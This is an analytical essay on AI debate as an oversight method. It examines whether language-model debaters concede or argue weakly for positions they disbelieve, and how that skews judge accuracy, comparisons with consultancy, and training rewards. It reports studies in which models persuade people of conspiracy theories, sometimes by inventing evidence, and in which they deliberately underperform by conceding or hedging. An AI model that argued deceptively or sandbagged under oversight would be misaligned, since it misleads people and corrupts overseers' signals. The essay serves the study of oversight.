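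The best evidence for separating these motives comes from research outside debate. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which tests whether models will try to persuade people of things. The researchers, led from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, instruct the model under test to persuade a simulated user of some claim over several turns. A separate model then judges whether the messages contain an attempt to persuade, regardless of whether the user changes its mind.

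The claims fall into six categories, from harmless facts ("Light travels faster than sound") and harmless opinions ("Cake is better than pie") to conspiracy theories and encouragement to commit crimes. In the first results, published in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), every model complied on the harmless topics. Even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, attempted persuasion in around 30% of cases on the most harmful topics.

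The follow-up by Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, is more relevant to debate because it covers Claude Opus 4.5, the debater in the mirror-life question. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 now made almost no attempts to persuade on plainly harmful topics, but they refused only 15–20% of the time on conspiracy theories and on claims that would undermine human control of AI. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost everything.

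The conspiracy theories include the claim that corporations orchestrate Ebola outbreaks, which is false and could do harm if people believed it. Models that refuse almost every request to encourage a crime will usually argue for such claims, so falsehood alone doesn't seem to make them refuse very often. Models should refuse even less often in an ordinary debate, because the judge knows that an experimenter assigned the sides, whereas the simulated user in this test is just the person the model is trying to persuade.

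That conclusion has a gap, because none of the six categories consists of harmless falsehoods, such as the claim that sound travels faster than light. A debate about a science-fiction story requires debaters to argue for such claims. If models argued for harmless falsehoods as readily as for harmless facts, while refusing to argue for some conspiracy theories, harm would explain most of the refusals. The test also counts weak attempts along with good ones, so it can't detect a model that agrees to argue and then argues badly.

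Refusals also depend on the set-up. Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion on about 90% of the plainly harmful topics when its reasoning effort was set to low, and on about 25% when it was set to high. Kowal and colleagues also removed two sentences from its prompt, one describing the exercise as a research study and one urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. Attempts fell to 75%. Debate prompts often contain similar framing, so a low refusal rate in one experiment may not carry over to another.

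### Honesty training or a lack of good arguments

Khan and colleagues weren't surprised that their debaters gave up, because training on human feedback promotes honesty. But a simpler explanation is that there is no persuasive argument for a wrong answer to an algebra problem, so a debater defending one will lose even if it is willing to deceive.

The pattern of concessions across tasks is consistent with debaters lacking arguments. Debaters often conceded when the wrong answer had little support, but rarely did so when a long story gave them plenty of misleading quotations to use. They conceded more often when a critic demanded improvements they couldn't make. Khan and colleagues also tried GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and had the impression that debaters didn't know enough to build a persuasive case.

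A lack of good arguments doesn't explain every concession, though. Telling a debater that its answer was wrong made it more likely to give up, even though the available arguments hadn't changed. Rewording the prompt and adding a message in which the model confirmed its side each changed how often models conceded, again without changing the available arguments. The first result is a little ambiguous, since a debater that had mistaken the wrong answer for the right one would learn something from being told. The effects of wording are harder to explain unless the model has some tendency to give up.

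A human debater with no good arguments usually bluffs rather than admitting it. A lack of arguments could therefore explain why a model gives a thin speech, but not why it plants an error and then points it out. Honesty training could be responsible, but so could training on mathematics, which may teach a model to check its working and correct mistakes. A model with that habit might expose its own planted error even if it had no reluctance to deceive.

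Honesty training does not seem to make models generally unable to argue against their beliefs, since the failures don't appear on every kind of question. The debaters in the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues had all been through training that encourages honesty, and they could still defend positions they disbelieved, without any special training in deception. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because those were largely moral questions, on which a model can find respectable arguments for either side without having to state anything false. The conspiracy theories in the persuasion tests are a harder case, and most models argued for those too.

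The two causes most likely work together. When a debater has no good argument, its training affects whether it bluffs, writes a weak argument or concedes. If so, concessions should become rarer as models get better at making plausible cases for wrong answers, even if their honesty training stays the same. Concessions should also become rarer when training rewards winning, and some critics in debate-training experiments did stop conceding.

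Khan and colleagues expected "helpful-only" models, which developers train to follow instructions without the usual safety training, to make better debaters on mathematics and exam questions. Comparing such a model with the released version of the same system would come close to separating the two explanations. If the helpful-only version bluffed on the train problem where the released version pointed out its own rounding, the cause would be the difference in training. If both gave up equally often, the cause would be the question or something both versions had learned earlier.

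## Whether models argue disbelieved positions less persuasively

A debater can follow its instructions, concede nothing, and still make a worse case for an answer it disbelieves than for one it believes. The 2025 study by Carro and colleagues tested this most directly, because it established what each model believed before the debates. The models won more often when they argued for what they believed, but it is much less clear that they won because they argued better.

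### Debates between models with known opinions

Carro and colleagues began with 300 questions that have no agreed answer. Most were moral scenarios that put the model in someone else's position. In one, the model is a personal trainer and must choose whether to claim more certifications than it has when a client asks about them. In another, it is a scientist and must choose whether to keep working on an invention after realising that the military will probably use it for mass destruction. Each model had to take a clear stance in at most 50 words. On 145 questions, the models' stances stayed the same when the wording changed, and these questions became the debate topics.

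The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Every pair of models debated each question twice, so that both models argued both sides. In simultaneous debate, the format that gives the cleanest results here, debaters write each round's speeches without seeing each other's. Each debater gave three speeches of about 200 words. The judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, which read every debate twice, the second time with the order of the speeches reversed. That came to 12 debates and 24 verdicts per question, or 3,480 verdicts in all.

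Overall, o3 was the most persuasive debater, with an Elo rating of 111, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 at 13, GPT-4o at −35 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at −88. Carro and colleagues then gave each model two separate ratings, one for arguing for its belief and one for arguing against it. All four models had a higher rating when they argued for their beliefs.

The result was the same in consultancy and in sequential debate, where the second debater reads the first one's speech before replying. In both formats, a model chose its side after reading a description of a judge who would probably disagree with it, such as a vindictive person who favours vigilante justice. It often switched to the side this judge would like, and the prompts then told it to address its arguments to this judge. The real judge was Haiku, with instructions to be objective. This mismatch is a flaw, since a model arguing against its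 belief may have lost because it aimed its case at the described judge instead of Haiku.

In sequential debates, Haiku also favoured the second speaker in all but one of the pairings. The debater that had chosen its side spoke first, so when it chose a side that both models disbelieved, its opponent had both the believed side and the advantage of speaking second.

### Better arguments that lose more often

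GPT-5-chat compared each model's arguments for and against that model's own beliefs. For all four models, it rated the arguments against the belief as clearer and more relevant, the opposite of what would be expected if models argue badly for positions they disbelieve. The two sides differed only slightly in aggression, with GPT-5-chat picking the argument for the believed side as the less aggressive one about 54% of the time.

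So the arguments for the disbelieved side were rated higher but lost more often. Carro and colleagues draw a parallel with the elaborate stories of human liars, which might explain the high ratings but not the losses. However, the 200-word limit left little room for elaboration.

An argument might also read well alone but become less convincing once an opponent replies. GPT-5-chat was given single arguments, while Haiku was given whole debates. This explanation would count in favor of debate, which is supposed to work by having opponents expose weak arguments. But the believed side also did better in consultancy, where there was no opponent. Haiku did ask the consultant questions, though, which may have exposed some of the weaknesses an opponent would have pointed out.

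A simpler explanation is that GPT-5-chat had to say which argument was clearer, while Haiku had to say which answer was right. In one scenario, a courtroom judge could take a large bribe to let a guilty defendant go. A reader can find the argument for taking the bribe clear and still think the judge shouldn't take it. If so, the debaters argued well for answers they disbelieved, but lost because Haiku disbelieved those answers too.

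This seems the most likely explanation of the conflict, partly because GPT-5-chat probably also shares most of the debaters' opinions. If agreement had influenced its ratings, they should have favoured the believed side. Swapping the judges could test this, with Haiku rating the single arguments and GPT-5-chat deciding the debates.

### A judge with the same opinions

Haiku usually picked the same answer to a question no matter which model argued for it. Over the repeats of a question, it chose its more frequent answer 84.5% of the time in simultaneous debates, 85.9% in sequential debates and 77.7% in consultancy. These rates are far higher than chance would produce. A judge who flipped a coin 24 times would choose its more frequent answer about 58% of the time, on average. Carro and colleagues conclude that Haiku's prior beliefs played a substantial part in its decisions.

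That could produce the whole result. Suppose Haiku shares the debaters' opinion on seven questions in ten, and picks the answer it prefers 84.5% of the time regardless of who argues for it. The believed side then wins

0.7 × 84.5% + 0.3 × 15.5% ≈ 64%

of the debates. This corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points for the believed side, even though these imaginary debaters argue both sides equally well.

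The debaters probably didn't disagree with one another often, though it would help if they did. Carro and colleagues give no figure for how often the models' beliefs differed, but they sort the questions by the moral rule the models followed, such as "Do not deceive", and describe the models as a group. For instance, the models consistently put keeping the law ahead of keeping a promise when the two conflicted. On the opinion questions, the only pattern they found was a preference for science, innovation and technology.

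Disagreement between two debaters wouldn't solve the problem by itself, either. The debaters swap sides for the second debate, so if they disagree, both argue for their beliefs in one debate and against them in the other. If they agree, for example that the judge should refuse the bribe, one argues for its belief and the other against it in each debate. The model arguing for its belief then always has the side both favour, so these matches alone can't show whether it argued better or had the side that Haiku preferred.

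Haiku's consistency doesn't prove that it was voting for its own opinion. It would also pick the same answer repeatedly if there were better arguments for refusing a bribe than for taking one. The same would happen if all four models argued more skilfully for refusing because they all believed in it, which is the effect Carro and colleagues were looking for.

The differences between models are weak evidence that the debaters contributed something. If the models shared the same beliefs and only the judge's opinions mattered, every model should have had about the same gap between its two ratings. In sequential debates, the gap was fairly small for o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and larger for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. In consultancy, however, o3 showed the strongest effect and GPT-4o one of the weaker ones. If o3 had a stable difficulty arguing against its beliefs, one wouldn't expect it to depend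 so much on the format.

### How to tell the debater's effort from the judge's agreement

A better test would keep the question, the side, the opponent and the judge the same, and vary only whether the debater believes what it is arguing. It needs two models that disagree. Say A believes answer X and B believes answer Y. Both argue both sides against the same third model, before the same judge. One can write a debater's chance of winning, as log-odds, in the form

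s + v + e,

where s is the debater's general skill, v is how well its side does against this opponent and judge, and e is the benefit of believing its side, which is zero when it disbelieves it. The judge's opinion is part of v. Then

(A for X − B for X) − (A for Y − B for Y) = 2e,

because the general skill of each model and the advantage of each side cancel out.

Suppose A wins 70% of its debates when arguing for X and 40% when arguing for Y, while B wins 60% for X and 50% for Y. Both do better with X, so X is the easier side to argue before this judge. But A's win rate is 10 points higher than B's on X and 10 points lower on Y. Half of that 20-point difference, 10 points, is roughly how much believing a side raises a debater's win rate. This is the effort gap, separated from the judge's preferences.

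The 2025 debates already include such comparisons for any question on which the four models disagreed. The data are public, so someone could count those questions and check whether the effect still appears on them. There may be too few to draw a firm conclusion. Researchers could get more comparisons by including models from developers with different political views, or by training two copies of one model to hold opposite opinions.

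Researchers can also control for the judge's opinion directly. In a 2026 study, Carro and colleagues asked judges what they believed about the general topic before the debate, and arranged for about half to start with the correct belief and half with the wrong one. The judges' prior beliefs should then help both sides about equally. But the debaters were all copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which must have known that most of the false statements were false, so the design still can't separate the effect of the debater's belief from the effect of the truth.

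### Correct and incorrect answers

The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues made the same kind of split for questions with known answers, rating each debater once for arguing the correct answer and once for arguing the incorrect one. The debaters were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5, plus a version of Gemini Pro 1.5 that wrote four speeches and submitted the most persuasive. The debaters gave only opening speeches, and Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 of these debates.

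Every debater had a higher rating when it argued for the correct answer. The advantage was clearest on what Kenton and colleagues call closed tasks, such as mathematics, logic and science questions, where the debaters have no source text hidden from the judge. A judge can often work out the answers to such questions without help, and this judge was as capable as the best debater. The pattern again suggests that the judge favoured answers it already agreed with, though Khan and colleagues found that wrong answers to mathematics problems are also hard to defend.

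Some advantage remained on the tasks where only the debaters could read the source article. The judge had much less information on those tasks, so this is better evidence that something about the debates favoured the truth. The advantage could still have come from the material in the article, since a debater with the correct answer usually has better passages to quote.

Part of the gap may come from honesty training, as Kenton and colleagues suspected, though their ratings don't show how much. They propose repeating the study with helpful-only models.

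Kenton and colleagues make one comparison in which the consultant always argues for a wrong answer but only sometimes believes it. Judges accepted the wrong answer more often when the consultant would have given it if asked directly, as one would expect if models argue better for what they believe. But the researchers think the questions the consultant got wrong were harder than average, which would make judges easier to mislead whatever the consultant believed.

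### Hedging and changing the subject

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) examines what a model does differently in spoken conversation when it argues against its usual view. In the study, 616 people in Britain rated, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether feminism has not gone far enough or has gone too far. Most then talked to GPT-4o for about ten minutes and answered again, while a control group only recorded their own views.

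Without instructions on which view to take, GPT-4o moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough" compared with the control group, which Frantzi and colleagues treat as evidence of the model's own tendency. When instructed to hold that view, it moved people 0.96 points towards it, but when instructed to hold the opposite view, it moved them only 0.38 points the other way.

Frantzi and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to label the transcripts, after checking its labels against their own. GPT-4o also hedged more when it argued that feminism had gone too far, doing so in 89% of those conversations and 56% to 66% of the others. It changed the subject to dodge a point in 55% of the "too far" conversations, compared with at most 27% of the others. It introduced evidence in 88%, compared with 98% when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough.

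The difference was largest among people who disagreed with GPT-4o. It engaged with their stated reasons 83% of the time when it argued for "not far enough", but only about 25% of the time when it argued for "too far". Yet people in the two groups found it about equally persuasive. A judge might therefore be less swayed by a debater without noticing that it was arguing weakly.

The difference in persuasion is less certain than it looks because it depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the conversation with no assigned view instead of the control group, the instructions moved people 0.59 points towards "not far enough" and 0.75 points towards "too far", so the asymmetry disappears and, if anything, reverses. Which baseline is right depends on why people drifted when GPT-4o had no instructions. If the model's own arguments moved them, those arguments would mostly disappear once it argued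 the other side, and the control group is the fair baseline. If people express more feminist views after discussing feminism with anyone, the same drift occurs in all three conditions, and the conversation with no assigned view is the fair baseline.

The prompt also asked GPT-4o to keep to its view only if the view was tenable, and never asked it to persuade anyone. A debate prompt gives the model less room to concede. Frantzi and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be fewer widely accepted arguments for "too far", and that they tested one model on one topic. The study is good evidence that GPT-4o argued more evasively for a view it didn't favour, but weaker evidence that disbelief caused the evasion.

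A model's hedging is weak evidence that it disbelieves a position unless we know how much it normally hedges. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang et al., 2026) compared essays by five language models with essays by people for the New York Times and the Boston Review. On two-sided questions from the Times, 76% of the human essays took a strong stance, compared with 63% of the models' essays, although the models could choose their side. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models gave roughly the same answer, that people should keep up essential hygiene but give up the neurotic pursuit of sterility.

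When Kim and colleagues asked for a varied set of essays, the models split almost evenly between the two sides, and the share of strong stances rose only to 66%. These models hedge whichever side they take. Frantzi and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing GPT-4o's hedging on the two sides.

Kim and colleagues also found that all six automatic evaluators they tested favoured essays whose main argument other writers had also made over essays with a unique one, in 59% to 75% of debates. A model judge with no opinion on a question could therefore still favour the mainstream side, which is often the side the debaters believe. In the 2025 belief study, however, GPT-5-chat's ratings favoured the side the debaters didn't believe, so the preference for familiar arguments evidently doesn't decide every comparison.

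### Persuading people of false claims

Results with human judges are harder to reconcile with the idea that models are generally weaker when arguing against their beliefs, but in some human studies, differences in persuasion may reflect the audience rather than the model's arguments. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that how much models moved people varied by issue and stance. The researchers didn't assign stances at random, so they caution that people who heard one stance may have been easier to persuade than those who heard the other.

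Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, avoided this by asking each person to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A language model then argued for or against it, with the direction chosen at random. The 3,996 participants began near the middle of a 100-point belief scale, so the models had about as much room to raise belief as to lower it. The researchers rated 91% of the theories false in their own fact-check. The models almost certainly disbelieved most of them, although the researchers did not ask the models what they believed.

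| Model | Fall in belief after arguing against the theory | Rise in belief after arguing for it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 11.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

With no instruction to be accurate, the false side did about as well as the true one on average. In the first two experiments, people rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them, much as GPT-5-chat preferred arguments for disbelieved positions. But the true side more often produced large shifts in the first experiment, where 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

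The first two rows come close to the helpful-only comparison that Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues wanted. Removing GPT-4o's safeguards increased its persuasiveness for conspiracy theories by less than two points, a difference that could easily be chance. However, the further training that removed its safeguards against harmful requests may have left its tendency to be honest largely intact. The standard model also had permission to lie.

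Explicitly requiring honesty had a much larger effect. When the prompt required accurate arguments, GPT-4o was almost two thirds less persuasive in arguing for the theories, but about as persuasive as before in arguing against them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to argue for a theory, it failed to do so and often argued against it. In the rest, it argued for the theory but was still only 64% as persuasive as the standard model. So honesty can weaken advocacy, at least when the prompt asks for it.

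GPT-5.2 was told to argue for conspiracy theories and allowed to invent evidence, but it argued against them 62.5% of the time and refused another 15.6% of the time. Belief in the theories fell by 14 points. Given the same prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 complied 97% of the time and raised belief more than any other model, although it made far fewer false claims than Grok 4 or Gemini 3 Pro.

A quiz experiment shows how much the result can depend on how persuasion is measured. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet chatted with people who were answering two-choice questions for money, and was instructed to steer them to either the right answer or the wrong one. People gave the answer Claude argued for 89% of the time when it was right and 46% when it was wrong.

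The apparent advantage for the truth reflects how much people already knew, since those who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised this to 82.4% when it argued for right answers and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for wrong ones. Its arguments for wrong answers therefore changed accuracy slightly more, by 15.1 points compared with 12.2.

Accuracy also had more room to fall than to rise, because people were usually right without Claude. Their odds of a right answer were about 2.4 to 1 without Claude, 4.7 to 1 with its help and 1.2 to 1 when it deceived them. Claude's help doubled the odds and its deception nearly halved them. These shifts are worth 119 and 113 Elo points, which is no real difference. Almost all of the 43-percentage-point gap in how often people followed Claude came from what they would have answered anyway. A debate judge's prior views could easily create a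 similar gap.

In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 was somewhat more effective at misleading people, which lowered their accuracy by 17.5 points, than at helping them, which raised it by 8.3. Some questions in the first experiment were forecasts, whose answers Claude can't have known, so arguing for a wrong answer didn't always mean arguing against its belief. But Claude did have to argue against its belief on much of the quiz, and it showed no sign of the collapse that Khan and colleagues saw when they told older models that their answers were wrong.

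The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues points to the same conclusion. When Claude Opus 4.5 acted as a consultant, arguing equally often for true and false statements, people's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. If the model had been noticeably more persuasive when arguing for true statements, accuracy should have gone up.

In each of these experiments, people heard from one model and no opponent, so the results are evidence about consultancy more than debate. They suggest that many recent models can argue forcefully for claims they disbelieve, but they don't show how such arguments fare against a rebuttal. Costello and colleagues provide limited evidence on this. After the first experiment, a second conversation corrected the false claims that GPT-4o had made for the theories, and belief fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. But the correction came last, and the researchers had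 already told people that the first conversation misled them, help that a debater wouldn't get.

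## How unequal effort changes what a debate result means

As Khan and colleagues noted, a debater that conceded whenever it learned it was on the wrong side would give the judge 100% accuracy and make the protocol useless. A debater that has only its own belief to rely on will sometimes concede when it is defending the right answer, and the judge will then get the question wrong.

An invented example shows what this does to judge accuracy. Two copies of a model debate, so they share a belief about which answer is right, and the belief is correct on a share p of the questions. The copy that has to argue against the belief concedes at rate c, and the judge always follows a concession. When nobody concedes, the judge is right with probability a₁ if the belief is correct and a₀ if it is wrong. Judge accuracy is then

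p[c + (1 − c)a₁] + (1 − p)(1 − c)a₀.

Suppose a₁ is 80% and a₀ is 60%, since questions that fool the model are probably harder for the judge too.

| How often the debater on the disbelieved side concedes | Accuracy where the model's belief is right | Accuracy where it is wrong | Overall, if the belief is right on 90% of questions | Overall, if it is right on 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 60% | 78% | 72% |
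| Half the time | 90% | 30% | 84% | 66% |
| Always | 100% | 0% | 90% | 60% |

With a well-informed model, debate seems to work better the more often the debater gives up when assigned an answer it believes is wrong. But if it always gives up in those cases, the judge's accuracy is the same as the model's own, so the experimenter could have skipped the debate and asked the model for its answer.

Concessions raise overall accuracy when p(1 − a₁) is larger than (1 − p)a₀, which here means the model must be right on more than 75% of questions. If a₁ and a₀ are equal, concessions raise accuracy whenever the model is right more often than the judge would be after a full-effort debate. Most experiments meet that condition, because researchers choose debaters that know more than the judge. When Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the whole story, it answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, compared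 with 75.6% when it judged debates without the story.

Macro-F1, a different summary statistic, would reveal the problem. Elasky and colleagues, whose judges decide whether a model's proposed answer is correct, use it instead of plain accuracy because accuracy can reward a judge for always giving the same verdict. An F1 score for one kind of verdict combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of cases deserving that verdict that it identifies. Macro-F1 averages the scores for correct and incorrect answers. For the well-informed model in the table, with the judge deciding whether the model's belief is correct, macro-F1 falls from 0.61 to 0.59 to 0.47 while accuracy climbs from 78% to 90%.

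### Debaters that argue, but less well

Weak advocacy has a similar effect but leaves no concession in the transcript. Suppose a judge would be right 70% of the time (odds of 7 to 3) if both debaters did their best. An effort gap of 1 in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), equivalent to 174 Elo points, multiplies the believed side's odds of winning by about 2.7. The judge would then be right 86% of the time when the model's belief is right and 46% of the time when it is wrong.

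If the model's belief is right on 90% of questions, overall accuracy rises from 70% to 82%. If it is right on 60%, overall accuracy stays at about 70%, even though the judge has become much more accurate on the questions the model gets right and worse than a coin flip on the rest. An experimenter who looked only at overall accuracy would miss this change.

The same calculation can be done in reverse for the debates that Khan and colleagues judged with GPT-4-Turbo, where the judge was right 75.6% of the time. If the debaters believed the right answer on 92.5% of questions and had an effort gap of 1, the judge would have been right only 58% of the time in full-effort debates. It was right 48% of the time with no help, so weak advocacy would account for almost two thirds of the apparent benefit of debate. Nobody has measured the effort gap in those debates, and it may well have been much smaller,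 but judge accuracy alone can't rule out a gap of 1.

There is some evidence against a gap this large in newer models. In a 2026 study, Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate scientific and technical topics on which its beliefs were probably almost always right, so a big effort gap should have helped nearly every judge. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%. That fall could be due to chance, but it is hard to explain if the debater argued much worse for falsehoods.

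### Comparing debate with consultancy

Unequal effort can easily favour consultancy over debate when the two are compared, because judges in consultancy tend to believe what they hear. This can happen even though every debate has one debater arguing for an answer it disbelieves, while a consultant with an assigned answer does so only about half the time.

In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker says the AI judge in earlier work believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Such a judge is right in 90% of consultancies for the true answer and 10% of those for the false one, or 50% overall. A concession by a consultant assigned the false answer usually turns an error into a correct verdict, so concessions can raise the judge's accuracy a lot.

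With a model that is right on 90% of questions, the comparison comes out like this:

| How often the model concedes on the disbelieved side | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 78% | 50% | 28 points |
| Half the time | 84% | 68% | 16 points |
| Always | 90% | 86% | 4 points |

Equal rates of conceding could hide most of debate's real advantage over consultancy, while unequal rates could exaggerate it. If debaters conceded half the time and consultants never did, debate would lead by 34 points. Consultants and debaters get different prompts, and small changes in wording affect how often models concede, so some of the difference between the two protocols may come from the prompts.

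Assigned consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that showing debate beats it amounts to showing that hearing both sides every time is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Weak advocacy makes the baseline harder to beat, because a consultant that argues badly for false answers misleads the judge less. An experimenter who got consultants to try harder would therefore weaken the baseline further.

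### Does accuracy rise with debater skill?

Some of the most encouraging results for debate link debaters' skill to the judge's accuracy. Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four language models, rated them in a tournament, and had each debate a copy of itself on new questions. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Kenton and colleagues found the same trend in 2024, though it was weaker. If the trend continues, debate should work better as models improve.

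An effort gap could produce the trend on its own, because better models also know more. Suppose the judge is still right 70% of the time in full-effort debates and the gap is still 1. If the debaters' beliefs go from 70% right to 95% right, judge accuracy rises from 74% to 84%, even though the judge is no better at following arguments and truth is no easier to defend. On the questions the model still gets wrong, the judge is still right 46% of the time.

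Best-of-N sampling gives a cleaner test because it doesn't change what a model believes. Khan and colleagues found that it also raised judge accuracy for both Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. If anything, the sampling should have narrowed the effort gap by throwing out half-hearted speeches, which would have lowered accuracy. The rise suggests that the true side had a real advantage in these debates. One weakness is that the same model picked the speeches and judged the debates. When Khan and colleagues used a different model to pick the speeches, the link between skill and accuracy was less pronounced.

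In consultancy, the same sampling made judges less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, so optimisation has more room to improve the case for wrong answers. We would expect the same pattern if an effort gap were closing. If the gap was also closing in the debates, having an opponent more than offset the loss of accuracy.

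Tuning debaters for Elo, as Khan and colleagues advise, gives some protection against unequal effort, since a debater that always gives up on the side it disbelieves loses about half its matches and gets a low rating. But Elo only compares debaters with one another, so if every debater in the tournament has the same effort gap, none of them loses rating because of it.

### Rewards that reinforce mistakes

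Developers would mostly want to use debate verdicts as training rewards, and for that purpose the judge's overall accuracy matters less than its accuracy on the questions the model gets wrong. If the judge is right more than half the time on those questions, the true answer earns more reward than the false one, and training tends to correct the mistake, but training makes the mistake worse if the judge is right less than half the time.

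In full-effort debates, a judge who is right 70% of the time would usually reward the truth, whether the model's own answer is right or wrong. But with an effort gap of 1, the model's mistaken answers win 54% of the time. Training then reinforces what the model already believed, right or wrong, even though overall accuracy rises to 82%. This happens when the effort gap exceeds the log-odds that the evidence alone would give the truth, about 0.85 here. In the example with concessions, it happens once the debater concedes more than one time in six.

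Elasky and colleagues explain that this kind of error is especially harmful because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model that the flawed reasoning behind it is acceptable, while failing to reward a right answer only withholds some encouragement. Kenton and colleagues also argued in 2024 that a training protocol needs a test for whether it amplifies a model's existing mistakes. Average accuracy is a poor test because a capable model's few mistakes barely affect it.

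### Judges that learn to read hesitation

So far the judge has simply found the stronger case more convincing. But a judge trained on questions with known answers can also learn to recognize signs that a debater doesn't believe its own argument.

A 2023 progress update from Anthropic describes extensive training of this kind. The judge also works with a fixed population of debaters and could learn their habits.

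Suppose the debaters' beliefs are right on 95% of the training questions, and their reluctance to argue against those beliefs is easy to recognise. A judge who always picks the more wholehearted debater is then right 95% of the time. If following the arguments would make the judge right only 80% of the time, training would favour picking the wholehearted debater. On questions where the debaters' beliefs are right only 60% of the time, the same judge would be right only 60% of the time, because it gets every question wrong that the debaters do. Testing the judge on more questions like the training ones wouldn't reveal the problem.

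Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge on 569 examples from debates between people. Training it to output only the correct letter made it more accurate, but training it to imitate the human judges' reasoning made it less accurate. They attribute this to the difficulty language models have with deliberation. A single letter doesn't reveal how the judge decided, so the result doesn't show whether it learned to spot reluctance. An experimenter could check by training a judge on such debates and testing it on questions where the debaters are confidently wrong.

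### Scoring the incentive to tell the truth

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing protocols. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which a model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of grade-school math problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the correct answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore be over 90% accurate on such problems while providing no oversight. It is equivalent to a debate in which the debater assigned the answer it doesn't believe always concedes.

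Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much more a model gains by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood:

ln t − ln f,

where t is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the model argues for it, and f is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the model argues for that. If t is 0.8 and f is 0.6, the score is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the score is zero, which is the right result for a protocol that rewards lies as much as the truth.

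This removes the effect of which answer a model chooses, but not the effect of how hard it tries. Suppose f is 0.6 only because the model argued half-heartedly for the false answer, and its best effort would have raised f to 0.75. The score would then have been 0.06 instead of the measured 0.29, and a model willing to lie well would have had far less reason to tell the truth.

Debate has no special protection here. When two copies of a model speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever copy one is scoring, so f is 1 − t. The agent score difference is then the log-odds the judge gives to the truth, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that it is equivalent to a measure of the judge's own score. An effort gap g adds g to the log-odds when the belief is right and subtracts g when it is wrong, so the average score changes by

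g(2p − 1).

Suppose a judge gives the truth a 70% chance in full-effort debates, which is 0.85 in log-odds. If the effort gap is 1 and the model's beliefs are right 90% of the time, the average log-odds for the truth rise to 1.65. This average rises whenever the model is right more than half the time, even in cases where accuracy would fall.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested their measure on 100 grade-school mathematics questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, using a version of the score that runs from −2 to 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format, while the judge alone scored 1.24 and consultancy only 0.28 to 0.37. If the consultants had often given up on false answers, the judge would have rejected those answers and the consultancy score would have been high. So either the consultants argued well for answers they almost certainly disbelieved, or the judge accepted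 those answers even when they were argued badly. The debaters had different prompts from the consultants, though, and may have behaved differently.

### Weak advocacy as evidence

One could object that judges should use unequal effort as evidence. If a model is honest and usually right, its reluctance to defend an answer is a good reason to doubt that answer. Carro and colleagues (2025) propose telling human judges that models are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe, so that the judges can give better rewards in training. In the first table, a judge who always followed the well-informed model's belief would be right 90% of the time, while one who judged full-effort debates would be right 78% of the time.

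This is a strong argument for finding out what the model believes, but the experimenter can do that by asking it before the debate. The belief and the verdict are then separate pieces of evidence, and the judge can weigh each by how reliable it is. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, a full-effort debate favours the truth 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the verdict agrees with the model, the model is right about 95% of the time. When they disagree, which happens on about a third of questions, the model is right 79% of the time, so those are the questions to send to an expert.

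The same debate is more useful if the model is right only 60% of the time. When the verdict contradicts the model's belief, that belief is right only 39% of the time, so the judge should overrule the model. Weak advocacy makes this calculation wrong because the verdict then partly reflects what the model believes. The verdict and the belief agree more often than they would if they were independent, and someone who treats them as independent counts the same belief twice.

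To use effort as evidence, a judge must also be able to recognise it. The 2025 debates suggest this is difficult, because an AI evaluator found the models' arguments clearer on the side they disbelieved. A judge told to trust the better-written case might have favoured answers the models thought were wrong.

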